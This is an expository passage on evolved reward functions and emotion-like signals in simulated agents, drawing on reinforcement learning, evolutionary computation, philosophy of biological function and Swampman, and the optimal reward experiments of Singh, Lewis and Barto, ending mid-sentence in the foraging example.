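# Evolved reward functions and emotion-like signals in simulated agents

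## Learning, evolution and function: the background

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) built a simulation in which prey inherit a number that determines how rewarding or punishing it is to see a predator. The number starts near zero and mutates from parent to child. Over many generations it often became negative without anyone setting its sign, so seeing a predator was punishing from birth.

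Most artificial agents that learn from reward use a reward function written by an engineer. In a smaller line of research, which draws on machine learning and artificial life, agents inherit their reward functions from ancestors, and the functions change under selection. Some of the resulting signals resemble fear, curiosity or hunger. These can be called *emotion-like signals*, meaning internal quantities that work in some respects as emotions do. The term does not imply that they are emotions or that anything feels them. Understanding this research requires some knowledge of reinforcement learning and evolutionary computation, and of an idea from the philosophy of biology about what a trait is for.

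### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal. At each moment the agent is in some *state*, which is the information it has about its situation. It takes an *action*, the state changes, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. The *reward function* is the rule that turns what the agent senses, does or undergoes into that number. The agent chooses actions using its *policy*, a mapping from states to actions or to probabilities of actions. Learning changes the policy so that it brings in more reward over the long run.

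The long run has a precise meaning here. If the rewards from now on are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so forth, the usual quantity to maximise is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes late rewards count for less than early ones. The *value function* gives this expected sum for each state, on the assumption that the agent goes on following its policy. Suppose that eating yields a reward of 1, nothing else yields anything, and γ is 0.9. The state just before the bite has a value of 1, the state one step earlier 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. Standing in the corridor that leads to the food earns no reward at all, yet the corridor has value.

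The agent has to estimate such values from experience. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, use a standard method, Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. After each step the agent revises the relevant entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions b available in s′, and α is a small step size. Each update moves the old estimate a little toward the reward plus the discounted value of the best next move. Over many repetitions, value spreads backward from the food to the corridor and then to the door. Other methods use no table and instead adjust the parameters of a neural network in the direction that raises expected reward. Kanagawa and Doya's prey learn this way.

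Barto and colleagues relate reward and value to an older distinction in animal psychology between primary and secondary rewards. Evolution has wired animals to respond to *primary rewards* because these rewards bear on reproductive success. *Secondary rewards* have become rewarding because the animal has learned that they predict primary ones. In an artificial agent, the reward function supplies primary rewards and the learned value function supplies secondary ones.

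This distinction is different from the one between external and internal rewards, because an animal's own brain generates all of its reward signals, including the ones that respond to food, as Barto and colleagues point out. It also doesn't separate bodily needs from curiosity. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn that exploring leads to anything good, and psychologists have taken this as a sign that exploration is rewarding in its own right.

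An agent might therefore flee from a predator because the sight is itself punishing, or because it has learned that the sight predicts a loss. An observer might see no difference. But an animal that dies in its first encounter with a predator cannot learn from it, which is why Kanagawa and Doya argue that survival requires an innate fear of predators. The argument is strongest for dangers that kill at first contact, because an animal that escapes with a wound may learn from the experience.

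Reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given. Barto and colleagues observe that most of its algorithms assume nothing about that function, except perhaps that its values are bounded. The function has to come from some other source, and evolution is one candidate.

### Evolution as an outer loop

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) divides it into variation, evaluation and selection. The algorithm starts with a population of candidates, each of which has a *genotype*, which can be a string of bits, a list of real numbers or sometimes a small program. It produces offspring by copying parents with random changes (*mutation*) and, in some versions, by mixing two parents (*crossover*). It then scores the offspring, and the high scorers become parents in the next round.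 The score stands in for *fitness*, which in biology means an organism's success at leaving offspring. The method doesn't need a formula for how a small change in the genotype would alter the score, so it can handle problems where none exists.

Evolution can search for policies directly, without individuals learning during their lifetimes. For example, one could have fixed policies each play many games of noughts and crosses, then copy those that won most. Selection depends only on the number of wins, so a brilliant move in a lost game gets no credit, while a win also credits moves that the policy never had occasion to play. An agent that learns values can revise its estimates after every move, which is why learning within a lifetime often makes far better use of experience.

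The two processes combine when the genotype encodes something that learning uses, such as a reward function. Bai and colleagues depict the general scheme as a pair of nested loops. The *inner loop* is an agent's interaction with its environment, during which it learns. The *outer loop* is evolution across lifetimes, which changes what or how later agents learn. When rewards evolve, one turn of the outer loop goes like this:

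1. An agent starts life with a reward function copied from its parent, plus mutations.
2. It learns a policy by trial and error, using that reward function.
3. The behaviour it has learned affects how many copies of its genotype reach the next generation.

Selection acts on a reward function only through the learning it produces. Barto and colleagues propose that the search over reward functions should pick up regularities that hold in all the environments an agent might face, while the values an agent learns in its lifetime pick up what holds in its own environment. Food, for example, is worth having in every environment, but its location varies, so each agent has to learn where to find it.

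Bai and colleagues, discussing the evolution of learning settings such as the step size, distinguish Darwinian methods, in which every newborn's network starts from random values, from Lamarckian ones, in which offspring also inherit what earlier agents learned. In population-based training, a Lamarckian method, a weaker agent copies the network and settings of a stronger one and then perturbs the settings. Bai and colleagues consider the Darwinian approach inefficient because each generation loses what the previous one learned. Kanagawa and Doya still take this approach, and their newborn prey inherit reward weights but no trained policy. This makes the effect of the rewards easier to study. If late generations avoid predators better than early ones did, the improvement must come from the inherited rewards or some change in the surroundings, since skill is not inherited.

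The third step depends on what counts as success. Under *explicit fitness*, the experimenter writes a score that determines which agents the algorithm copies. Barto and colleagues, for example, count the food an agent eats over its lifetime, separately from the reward that drives its learning. A workable score can be hard to write. In *Evolution of sustained foraging in 3D environments with physics* (2011), the experimenters first scored simulated organisms by how far they travelled toward a food source. The best organisms barely moved, because the score gave too little credit for locomotion in the early stages, so the experimenters added a term for overall distance travelled. Neither term rewarded reaching the food, so they also added a bonus for that.

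Under *endogenous fitness*, agents live, die and reproduce by the rules of the simulated world, and their reproductive success results from those rules rather than from a score the program computes. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, each agent has a store of energy that rises when it eats and falls when it moves. An agent dies if its energy falls below zero. It may also die by chance before then, and this risk grows with age and hunger. Agents with more energy are more likely to produce a child.

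Even when fitness is endogenous, researchers design much of the simulated world. Kanagawa and Doya tuned the chances of birth and death so that both species could maintain adequate populations. They also chose the sight of a predator as one of the things that could carry a reward, but left the sign and size of that reward to selection.

### What a trait is for

Whether an evolved aversion counts as fear may depend on what the aversion is for, and philosophers of biology have argued at length about what it means for a trait to be for something. Their usual example is the heart, which regularly pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a side effect, even though doctors can use it.

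The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Pumping is the heart's function because it explains why animals have hearts, while the thumping sound is only a side effect. This account seems right, but it also seems to put the effect before its cause, since a heart must exist before it can pump.

A trait's evolutionary history resolves the puzzle. In *Functions as Selected Effects*, Neander (1991) holds that the proper function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. This *selected-effects function* helps explain why the trait exists now. Hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them leave descendants. Those hearts also thumped, but the thumping did nothing to increase the number of descendants, so thumping is not their function.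 Garson, a recent defender of the theory, uses the example of zebra stripes, which on the leading hypothesis deter biting flies. If striped zebras outbred stripeless ones for that reason, then deterring flies is part of the causal explanation of why zebras have stripes today.

Millikan's 1989 paper *In Defense of Proper Functions* gives a broader definition with two branches. Roughly, an item has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier items that performed the function and it exists because they did. An item also has a proper function if it was produced by a device whose own function is to get the job done by producing things of this sort. Millikan calls functions of the second kind derived. A can opener built on an entirely new principle can therefore have a function even though no earlier can opener resembles it. Millikan also counts learned behaviours among the things that have proper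 functions. She denies any overlap with Wright, whose "because" was not a claim about the past.

Critics often object that "function" can hardly mean "selected effect", because William Harvey discovered what the heart does while knowing nothing about natural selection. Millikan replies that she is offering a theoretical definition, like the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, which need not match what speakers have in mind. Neander accepts the historical account but disagrees with this defence of it, arguing that conceptual analysis can support the account.

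The main attraction of the account is that it explains how a trait can malfunction. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function, so the heart is defective and not merely unusual. According to Garson, a trait's history determines whether it has a function and what that function is, while its present condition determines whether it can perform that function. A simulated prey animal might inherit an aversion that kept its ancestors away from predators, but have a faulty sensor that triggers the aversion at the sight of food. If selection in a simulation counts as selection, that aversion is malfunctioning.

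Paul Sheldon Davies argues that historical accounts of function make malfunction impossible. If something must have the capacity that selection favoured to count as a heart, then an organ without that capacity is not a heart, and so cannot be a malfunctioning one. In response, Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Malfunction defended*, accepts that the accounts need adjustment and proposes two conditions that a trait must meet to belong to a functional kind.

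Defining function by history also has a consequence that many people find absurd, as Millikan's own example shows. She imagines a molecule-for-molecule double of a person, formed by accident from scattered particles. The double's heart pumps as well as the original's, but on her account pumping is not its function, because the heart was neither copied from anything nor produced by a device with a function. Millikan compares it to fool's gold, which resembles gold but lacks its underlying nature, and adds that nothing so complex has ever arisen without the right kind of past.

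The main alternative is causal-role function. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) identifies a part's function with the capacity that helps explain what the system containing it can do. The part must actually have this capacity, but the part's origin does not matter. By that standard, the double's heart has the same function as the original's. In *Biofunctions* (2002), Millikan regards the two notions of function as different, overlapping and equally legitimate.

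Those who think functions depend on history disagree about how much history is needed. Garson thinks selection can create functions without reproduction, provided that some things in a population last longer than others because of what they do. For example, an infant learns that a piercing cry brings its father and keeps the cry for that reason, which Garson thinks is enough to give the cry a function. The obvious objection is that this account assigns functions to too many things. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody supposes that their hardness has the function of resisting erosion. Garson replies by restricting what counts as a population. If this reply succeeds, some of what an agent learns within its lifetime could also have a selected-effects function.

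The prey's inherited aversion spread over many generations because of what it did for the prey's ancestors. A *trained-only agent* has no reproducing ancestors. Learning, or gradient descent (the stepwise adjustment of a network's parameters to reduce an error), has shaped it, though it may contain a signal that plays the same role. Cummins would assign the two signals the same function, but on Neander's account the trained one has no proper function. Some definitions of emotion include such a historical condition. If one of them is correct, do agents with evolved rewards qualify as having emotions where trained-only agents do not?

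## What a historical definition of emotion requires

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that an emotion is an adaptation. They define an adaptation by how it came to exist, so on their account a state with a different origin would not be an emotion, however much it resembled one. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse defends a looser version of this idea. The philosopher Paul Griffiths also appeals to the past, but groups some emotions by common descent rather than by what selection favoured.

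### Emotions as adaptations to recurring situations

Tooby and Cosmides start from the premise that behaviour matters in evolution through its long-term effect on reproduction, which an animal cannot observe when it has to act. The animal can only use cues, which are detectable things that tended to accompany undetectable ones in its ancestors' world. Nightfall, for instance, is a cue that an ambush would be hard to spot in time. Because no two nights are exactly alike, the animal also needs a way of sorting events into types, and selection keeps the ways of sorting that lead to useful decisions.

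Tooby and Cosmides use the term *situations* for combinations of conditions that recurred over many generations, such as being chased by a predator, going short of food or discovering a mate's infidelity. To cope with a situation, many parts of the body and mind have to work in a particular way at the same time, and an emotion is the mode of operation in which they do so. When a person hears rustling in the bushes at night, for example, fear may sharpen their hearing and make human and animal shapes easier to pick out, so that harmless shadows look threatening. Fear also changes breathing and circulation, draws attention away from other tasks and affects what the person learns from the episode.

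To describe an emotion fully, a researcher would have to identify the recurring situation, the response that worked best in it on average, and the cues that indicated it. The description would also have to include the procedures that detect the cues, those that determine whether the situation is present, and those that rank it against competing situations. Ranking is necessary because an animal can be starving and hunted at once and cannot feed while it flees. Finally, the description would cover the signal sent to all the relevant mechanisms and each mechanism's own rule for responding to it.

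Deciding whether the situation is present depends on the consequences of each error as well as on which answer is most likely. Tooby and Cosmides imagine someone about to walk under a tree that might hide a predator. Even if the tree is 95% likely to be safe, they argue, it usually makes sense to go round it. If p is the probability of an attack, C is the loss from an attack and c is the loss from the detour, going round is better whenever pC is greater than c. If the loss from an attack is a thousand times the loss from a detour, going round is better at any probability above one in a thousand. Most of the alarms will then be false, even though the mechanism is working as it evolved to.

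The historical part of the account is its definition of an adaptation. Tooby and Cosmides define this roughly as a set of characteristics that recurs across generations and develops from inherited instructions. The genetic basis of these characteristics became established in the species because they dealt with a stable, recurring feature of the environment, and doing so spread that genetic basis better than the alternatives did at the time. The definition does not require the characteristics to be useful today.

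Tooby and Cosmides give the example of the Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups and later showed little sexual interest in one another. They attribute this to a mechanism that treats close company in early childhood as a sign of kinship, which it reliably was among human ancestors. In the kibbutz, the mechanism turned people away from suitable partners, but it is still an adaptation for avoiding incest.

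### Untidy states with several functions

Nesse took a similar view the same year in *Evolutionary Explanations of Emotions* (1990). He described emotions as specialised states, shaped by natural selection, that increase fitness in specific situations, and he matched subtypes of fear to different kinds of threat. In *Tacit Creationism in Emotion Research*, he later argued that researchers cannot agree on what emotions are because they think of emotions as parts of a designed machine. He would rather ask how emotions came to exist.

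An emotion has several functions and may share them with other emotions, whereas a machine part usually has one. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse comments on his 1990 paper and gives an emotion only a very general function, which is to adjust many aspects of an individual in ways that raise fitness in a certain kind of situation. These situations overlap, so the emotions do too. Nesse compares them to blues, jazz, and rock and roll, which have clear central examples but no clear borders. Nesse and Ellsworth (2009) add that selection has only partly separated the subtypes of emotion from the generic states that came before them.

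Nesse also expects less coordination among an emotion's components than Tooby and Cosmides do. People can show the other signs of an emotion without consciously feeling it, whereas a car's transmission makes all its adjustments together when the driver changes mode. Some evolutionary theorists go further and deny that specialised emotion mechanisms exist. Del Giudice regards the disagreement over whether they exist as the most significant division in the evolutionary study of emotion.

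### Grouping emotions by descent

Griffiths argues in his 1997 book, *What Emotions Really Are*, and again in *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?*, that emotion is not a natural kind. By this he means that its members are not similar enough for findings about some of them to carry over to the rest. He compares the word "emotion" to "jade", which covers two different minerals. Someone poked sharply in the back while queuing may spin round with a threatening face before having time to think. Someone else may feel guilty for weeks about a failing marriage, and the guilt may shape careful decisions. Griffiths doubts that one theory will explain both.

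Griffiths calls the quick, automatic responses affect programs, or basic emotions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* lists them as surprise, anger, fear, sadness, joy and disgust. He groups them by *homology*, similarity due to descent from a common ancestor, rather than by *analogy*, where unrelated traits have come to do the same job. Fear in people is homologous to fear in chimpanzees and rats, but fear in rats is only analogous to fear in octopuses.

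His reason is that psychologists want to discover mechanisms, and homologous traits tend to share mechanisms even after their functions have diverged. This is why the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux could base an account of fear in the human brain largely on rats. Analogous traits, such as the wings of bats and birds, are alike on the surface but tend to be less similar the more closely one examines them.

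Griffiths's approach is historical but does not depend on adaptation, since a trait can be inherited from an ancestor whether or not selection favoured what it does now. Its categories also don't match everyday emotion words. In *Don't Give Up on Basic Emotions*, Scarantino and Griffiths argue that only some forms of fear and anger are biologically basic, and that the everyday categories "fear" and "anger" are not.

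### A checklist and three test cases

These accounts can be turned into six criteria. The first five combine Tooby and Cosmides' definition of an adaptation with what they and Nesse say about emotions, and the sixth comes from Griffiths.

1. Ancestors differed in the state, or in how readily they entered it, and their offspring inherited the difference.
2. Selection favoured the state for a particular effect or cluster of effects.
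3. That effect met a problem that recurred over many generations.
4. The state coordinates several processes at once, such as attention, learning and movement.
5. Organisms have the state today because of that selection.
6. For Griffiths only, the state shares its ancestry with emotions in other animals.

Two of these requirements need care. The heritable variation must be in the past, because successful selection tends to remove it. Tooby and Cosmides point out that a gene no longer creates heritable differences between individuals once everyone has it. The phrase "because of that selection" also does not specify how long ago the selection happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of penguins, whose ancestors' forelimbs were for flying. Some philosophers, including Griffiths, therefore let recent selection determine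 a trait's function.

Here is how the list applies to fear of a predator, an ordinary thermostat and the reflex that shuts the eye when something comes near.

| Criterion | Human fear | Thermostat | Blink reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heritable variation among ancestors | Probably | No | Probably |
| Selection for an effect | Probably | No, an engineer chose it | Probably |
| A problem that recurred over generations | Yes | No | Yes |
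| Coordination of several processes | Yes | No | Very little |
| Present today because of that selection | Probably | No | Probably |
| Shared ancestry with animal emotions | Yes | No | No, only with animal reflexes |

The entries for fear include the word "probably" because psychological traits leave no fossils. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that researchers often lack the historical evidence to show that a trait spread because it raised fitness. Tooby and Cosmides rely instead on an argument from improbability. If many features of a state fit an ancestral problem closely, efficiently and reliably, chance is a poor explanation of the fit. The argument is good for fear of predators, since a pounding heart, fast breathing and tense muscles all help an animal to run. It is much weaker for an emotion such as guilt, because it is harder to identify the ancestral problem or decide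 which features are part of the response.

People also fear things that their distant ancestors never met, such as guns, which seems to conflict with the requirement that the problem be old. Tooby and Cosmides would reply that the recurring pattern can be abstract. An animal might treat as dangerous anything that makes others of its kind shriek and flee, so a new object could trigger an old response. This reply is plausible, but it makes the criterion easier to meet, since almost any new threat resembles some old one if both are described generally enough.

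The thermostat meets none of the requirements, though it arguably has a history, since manufacturers copy the models that work and drop the ones that don't. On Millikan's broad definition of function, which does not require genes, that could be enough to give its switch a function. It would still not have an emotion, because all it does is turn the heating on and off.

A more elaborate device is a harder test for the definition. Suppose a building's control system detects smoke and then closes the fire doors, starts the fans, sends the lifts to the ground floor and suspends its routine energy-saving program. The system coordinates several processes in response to a type of situation, so only the historical criteria prevent its response from counting as fear.

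The blink reflex, by contrast, has about as good a claim to a history of selection as fear does, but it falls short on coordination. Tooby and Cosmides list reflexes among the things that emotions regulate, so a frightened person may blink more readily. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead distinguishes the two by evaluation. On most theories, an emotion involves some evaluation of the stimulus, while a reflex is a direct response to it. Neither distinction is sharp, since Griffiths's affect programs are themselves fast and highly automatic, and a full-body startle involves much more than the eyelids.

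### Why require a history?

One argument for the requirement is that a trait's useful effect may be accidental. Darwin's example was the sutures in the skulls of newborn mammals, the seams that let the head change shape during birth. Young birds and reptiles have them too, though they only have to get out of an egg, so Darwin inferred that the sutures arose from the way skulls grow and proved useful for birth later. Someone who looked only at newborn mammals would mistake the sutures for an adaptation for birth. Emotions have useful accidental effects as well. Fear makes people sweat, which helps lie detectors work, but no one supposes that sweating evolved for that purpose.

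A second argument concerns disorder. Suppose a woman has a panic attack in a supermarket where nothing threatens her. Her fear mechanism may be faulty, or it may be sound and have given a false alarm. Counting her false alarms would not help much in telling which, because a sound mechanism produces plenty of them when a false alarm does little harm and a missed danger does a lot. One would need to know what the mechanism is supposed to do, which on the historical view depends on what selection favoured. Garson values this standard because it does not depend on present opinion. For him, whether attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is a dysfunction or just a different way of thinking depends on how it evolved, not on what society finds convenient.

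Some opponents of the historical view define malfunction as a statistically unusual way of working. Garson's discussion of the ruff, a wading bird, suggests that this definition may not be enough, because rare traits can work properly. About 1% of male ruffs look like females, and the features that make them look that way still have functions.

The third argument is about explanation. Tooby and Cosmides reason that when an animal's behaviour suits its circumstances, this is either a coincidence or the result of some systematic cause. They know of only one process that can build complex functional design over time, natural selection, "aside from intelligent manufacture". The coordination found in an emotion therefore calls for an explanation, but the exception for manufacture means that the explanation need not be evolutionary. The building's control system, for example, is coordinated because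 engineers designed it that way.

Explaining how emotions arose is also different from defining what they are. Selection may well be the reason every fearful animal on Earth is capable of fear, but it would not follow that nothing could be afraid without a history of selection. Tooby and Cosmides were trying to explain the emotions of evolved organisms, and their argument that selection produced those emotions does not by itself show that only selection could produce an emotion.

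### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson described the best-known case against historical requirements, which resembles Millikan's accidental double. Lightning destroys Davidson's body in a swamp and happens to turn a dead tree into an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy articles, and no one can tell the difference. Davidson himself denied that Swampman had any thoughts. He thought Swampman could not recognise the friends because it had never met them.

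Most people who use the Swampman story draw the opposite conclusion. Davidson was writing about thought and meaning, but the story easily applies to emotion too. Suppose a bear comes out of the trees. Swampman's heart pounds, he forgets everything else and he runs. If fear requires a history of selection, he is not afraid of the bear, and many would take this implication as proof that fear does not require one.

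Consciousness raises a further problem for historical definitions. Many philosophers find it plausible that what a being feels at a given moment depends only on its physical condition at the time. If so, Swampman feels exactly what Davidson would have felt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of historical accounts can reply in two ways. They can deny that feelings depend only on present physical condition, or they can accept that Swampman feels something but deny that his state is about anything. Neander has given the second reply. Applied to emotion, it would mean that Swampman has the feeling of terror without being afraid *of the bear*. This seems harder to accept for fear than for a belief about philosophy, since many people think fear is mostly a feeling.

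Neander also tries to explain why the intuition is so strong. She argues that people are used to inferring functions from the appearance of design, and that this habit misleads them when they imagine a case in which the appearance is an accident. This could well be right about Swampman's heart, but it is less convincing about his mind, because the intuition that he is frightened seems to rest on how he behaves and what he might feel, not on beliefs about what his organs are for.

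In *On Swampkinds* (1996), Millikan replies with a theory of scientific categories. She defines a real kind as a group whose members are alike for a good reason, so that what one learns from some of them reliably holds for others. Human beings resemble one another because they share an evolutionary history. Swampman resembles them by accident, so he does not belong to their kind. Millikan and Neander both use the comparison with water to argue that a Swampman with thoughts, like water that is not H₂O, may be easy to imagine but still impossible.

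One objection is that we have good reason to expect Swampman to act like Davidson, since their bodies match molecule for molecule and obey the same laws. But Millikan takes the sciences of the mind to generalise over species, and no two ordinary people match this closely. If Swampman's behaviour can be predicted only by comparing him with Davidson, he adds nothing to a science of human fear. So the disagreement is partly about what the category of fear is for.

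Papineau, another defender of historical theories, treats them as scientific reductions and, in later work, as claims about the actual world. An imaginary creature cannot refute such claims, so he does not need to show that the intuition is false. *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* (Peters, 2014) responds with a version of the objection that relies on real organisms. Papineau's defence also offers little help with other real things that have no history of selection, such as trained-only agents.

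Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, accepts much of Millikan's reply but uses Swampman for a different purpose. He imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling either which man it has. Both teams would study memory and navigation with the same methods, and Richmond sees no way in which the team with Swampman would do worse. He concludes that explanations of this kind do not depend on selection history. His argument removes selection history and checks whether the explanation still works, much as researchers in a lesion study remove part of an animal's brain and check whether it can still do a task. Richmond need not assume that Swampman has any thoughts, just as the researchers need not assume that the damaged animal is normal.

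Richmond restricts his conclusion to explanations of how a system works, and grants that history matters to the question of how the system evolved. That restriction also seems right for fear. Either laboratory could work out how its subject detects a bear and which changes follow, but only the team studying Davidson could correctly add that he reacts this way because his ancestors escaped from predators.

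The argument from disorder is weaker. Richmond cites the philosopher Louise Antony's remark that an oncologist would be just as interested in treating a patient from the swamp as one from Dallas. A psychiatrist would presumably also treat a Swampman with crippling panic attacks. But on the historical view, nothing in him could malfunction, at least at first, so either the psychiatrist is not treating a disorder or disorder does not always require a history.

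### Which criteria are about the past

Swampman also helps sort the six criteria. He is now physically identical to Davidson, so any criterion that Davidson meets and Swampman fails must concern the past. Swampman meets the coordination criterion, which a researcher could test without knowing his origin. He fails the two criteria about selection, which are both strictly historical. The one that mentions today is historical too, because meeting it depends on why the state is present, not just on whether it is.

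The criteria about heritable variation and recurring problems concern the past, but each has a similar version that concerns only the present. A biologist can measure heritable variation in a living population, and an observer can ask whether a state suits a problem that an animal regularly meets now. Neither shows that selection took place. Someone who rejects the history requirement could keep coordination and present suitability as the test of an emotion. The building's control system might then qualify, unless the test also required something else, such as feeling or a richer kind of evaluation.

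Griffiths's criterion is also strictly historical, but the history it requires is common descent. Octopus fear may have evolved under selection for escaping danger, and so meet the first five criteria, without descending from the same ancestral response as human fear. Griffiths could still accept that octopuses have emotions, but he would consider their fear a poor guide to the mechanisms of ours. A simulated lineage would fail this criterion however long it had evolved, because it does not descend from animals.

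## The optimal reward problem: why the best reward is not fitness itself

Selection favours whatever raises fitness, and Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) found in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that learning agents often achieve higher fitness with a reward other than fitness itself. A reward equal to fitness would give one point for each surviving child and nothing for anything else. In their simulations, agents rewarded only for the events that counted as fitness ended their lives with less fitness than agents also rewarded for drinking or for opening boxes. A year later, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues extended the work to a different kind of learner and found a much larger effect.

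### Defining the best reward

Both papers treat the choice of a reward function as an optimisation problem. The optimal reward function r⋆ is

r⋆ = arg max over r in R of 𝔼[ F(h) ], where E ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), E⟩

The symbols have the following meanings:

- A is everything about the agent except its reward function, including its senses, its memory and its learning algorithm.
- R is the set of reward functions that this agent could use, and r is any one of them. A(r) is the agent when it learns with r.
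- E is an environment, and P is the probability distribution that it comes from. The sign ~ means "drawn at random from".
- ⟨A(r), E⟩ is the interaction between the agent and the environment, and h is the history it produces, a record of everything the agent observed and did in its lifetime.
- F(h) is the fitness of that history, a single number.
- 𝔼 is the average over environments and histories, and "arg max" picks out the r for which this average is highest.

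To estimate the average for one reward function, a researcher draws an environment at random, places an untrained agent in it, lets the agent learn until the end of its life and computes F. The researcher repeats this many times with new environments and takes the mean. The agent never has access to F and only tries to increase the reward from r.

R always includes a *fitness-based* reward, which rewards only the events that count toward fitness. The best reward function in R therefore cannot do worse than the fitness-based one. The definition doesn't determine how much better the best one is, or what it rewards.

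### Thirst and the two boxes

The 2009 paper begins with an agent that needs food and water. It lives on a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. One corner always has food and another always has water, but the corners differ between environments. The agent gains a point of fitness for every step it is not hungry, and a meal keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst has a 10% chance of returning on each step.

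Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a reward to every combination of hunger and thirst. Agents lived for 75,000 steps and were hungry for nearly all of them, so the rewards for hungry states mattered most. The best reward function gave −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.05 for being both, which is in effect a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had a penalty of this kind. The penalty also had to be about the right size, because agents with too large a penalty drank so much that they ate too little.

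An agent with a fitness-based reward can also learn to value water, because drinking makes later meals possible. But it has to discover this connection, whereas an agent with the thirst penalty has a reason to drink from birth and only has to learn where the water is.

The boxes experiment uses the same grid, with a box in two of the four corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open, when the food escapes, so the agent must eat on the step right after opening it. An open box has a 10% chance of closing on each step, and once closed it contains food again. Each meal adds one to fitness.

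In one condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so nothing an agent did in the first half of its life could raise its fitness directly. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on hunger and the state of the boxes but not on the agent's location, and averaged the results over 200 environments. The table gives the reward values they found.

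| Agent's situation | Food throughout: best reward | Food throughout: best fitness-based | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
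| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both conditions, the best reward function favours opening a box even when the agent gets nothing to eat. When food is available throughout, the half-open state has a positive reward. When food comes late, the same state has a reward of −0.01, which is still an incentive because every other hungry state has a reward of −0.05.

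The agents with the best reward therefore spent the first half of their lives running between empty boxes and opening them. By the time food appeared, they had already learned to go to the boxes and open them, and their fitness rose at an almost constant rate from then on. Agents with the fitness-based reward only then started to learn that opening boxes leads to food. They also tended to wait beside one box until it closed, although walking to the other box takes less time than the ten steps a box stays open on average.

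Rewarding the boxes too strongly did harm, as it did with water. Agents with some of the 54,000 reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but did not stop to eat.

The penalties for hunger encourage the agent to explore. A newborn agent's value estimates are all close to zero. If each hungry step brings a small penalty, the estimates for actions it has tried soon become negative, so it tries the others, whose estimates are still near zero. A fitness-based reward that gave exactly zero for hunger did much worse, probably because it lacked this effect. The size of a penalty in an optimal reward function may therefore depend more on how the agent learns than on how harmful the penalised state is.

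These results depend on the experimenters' choices. They picked the candidate reward values after some experience with the boxes, and they set the chance of a box closing so that moving between boxes would work better than waiting at one. The experiment shows that a reward for play can be optimal, but not how often it would be.

### The forager that gets stuck

In the 2010 foraging experiment, a simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only when they are on the same square, and its fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

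This agent learns a model of its world by counting how often each action in each state has led to each next state and treating these frequencies as probabilities. At every step, it computes the best plan according to this model. If it has never tried an action in some state, it assumes that the action does nothing. It also assumes that what happens next depends only on its current observation and action, which is false because the bird can use its past to rule out some places where the worm might be.

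Singh and colleagues considered reward functions of the form

reward = b₁ × fed + b₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here "fed" is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The second term rewards the agent for doing something it has not done recently. It is 0 if the agent did the same thing one step ago, 0.9 if ten steps ago and 0.99 if a hundred steps ago. The weights b₁ and b₂ determine how much each term counts. With b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, the reward is purely fitness-based.

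The best reward function had weights of 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty, and birds with it ate 408.7 worms on average. Birds that moved at random averaged 60.5. Birds with the fitness-based reward averaged 1.1, which suggests that most of these birds ate only once.

An agent that plans to eat does much worse than one that does not plan at all because of what it learns from its first worm. At first, the planning bird knows of no way to get a reward, so all actions look equally good and it wanders at random until it finds a worm. Its model now contains exactly one route to food, stepping into the end of that corridor. But the next worm is always somewhere else. Each time the bird steps in and finds nothing, the estimated chance of a worm falls but never reaches zero, because the step worked once. No other route has ever led to food, so the bird keeps returning to a place where no worm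 will appear until it has eaten elsewhere.

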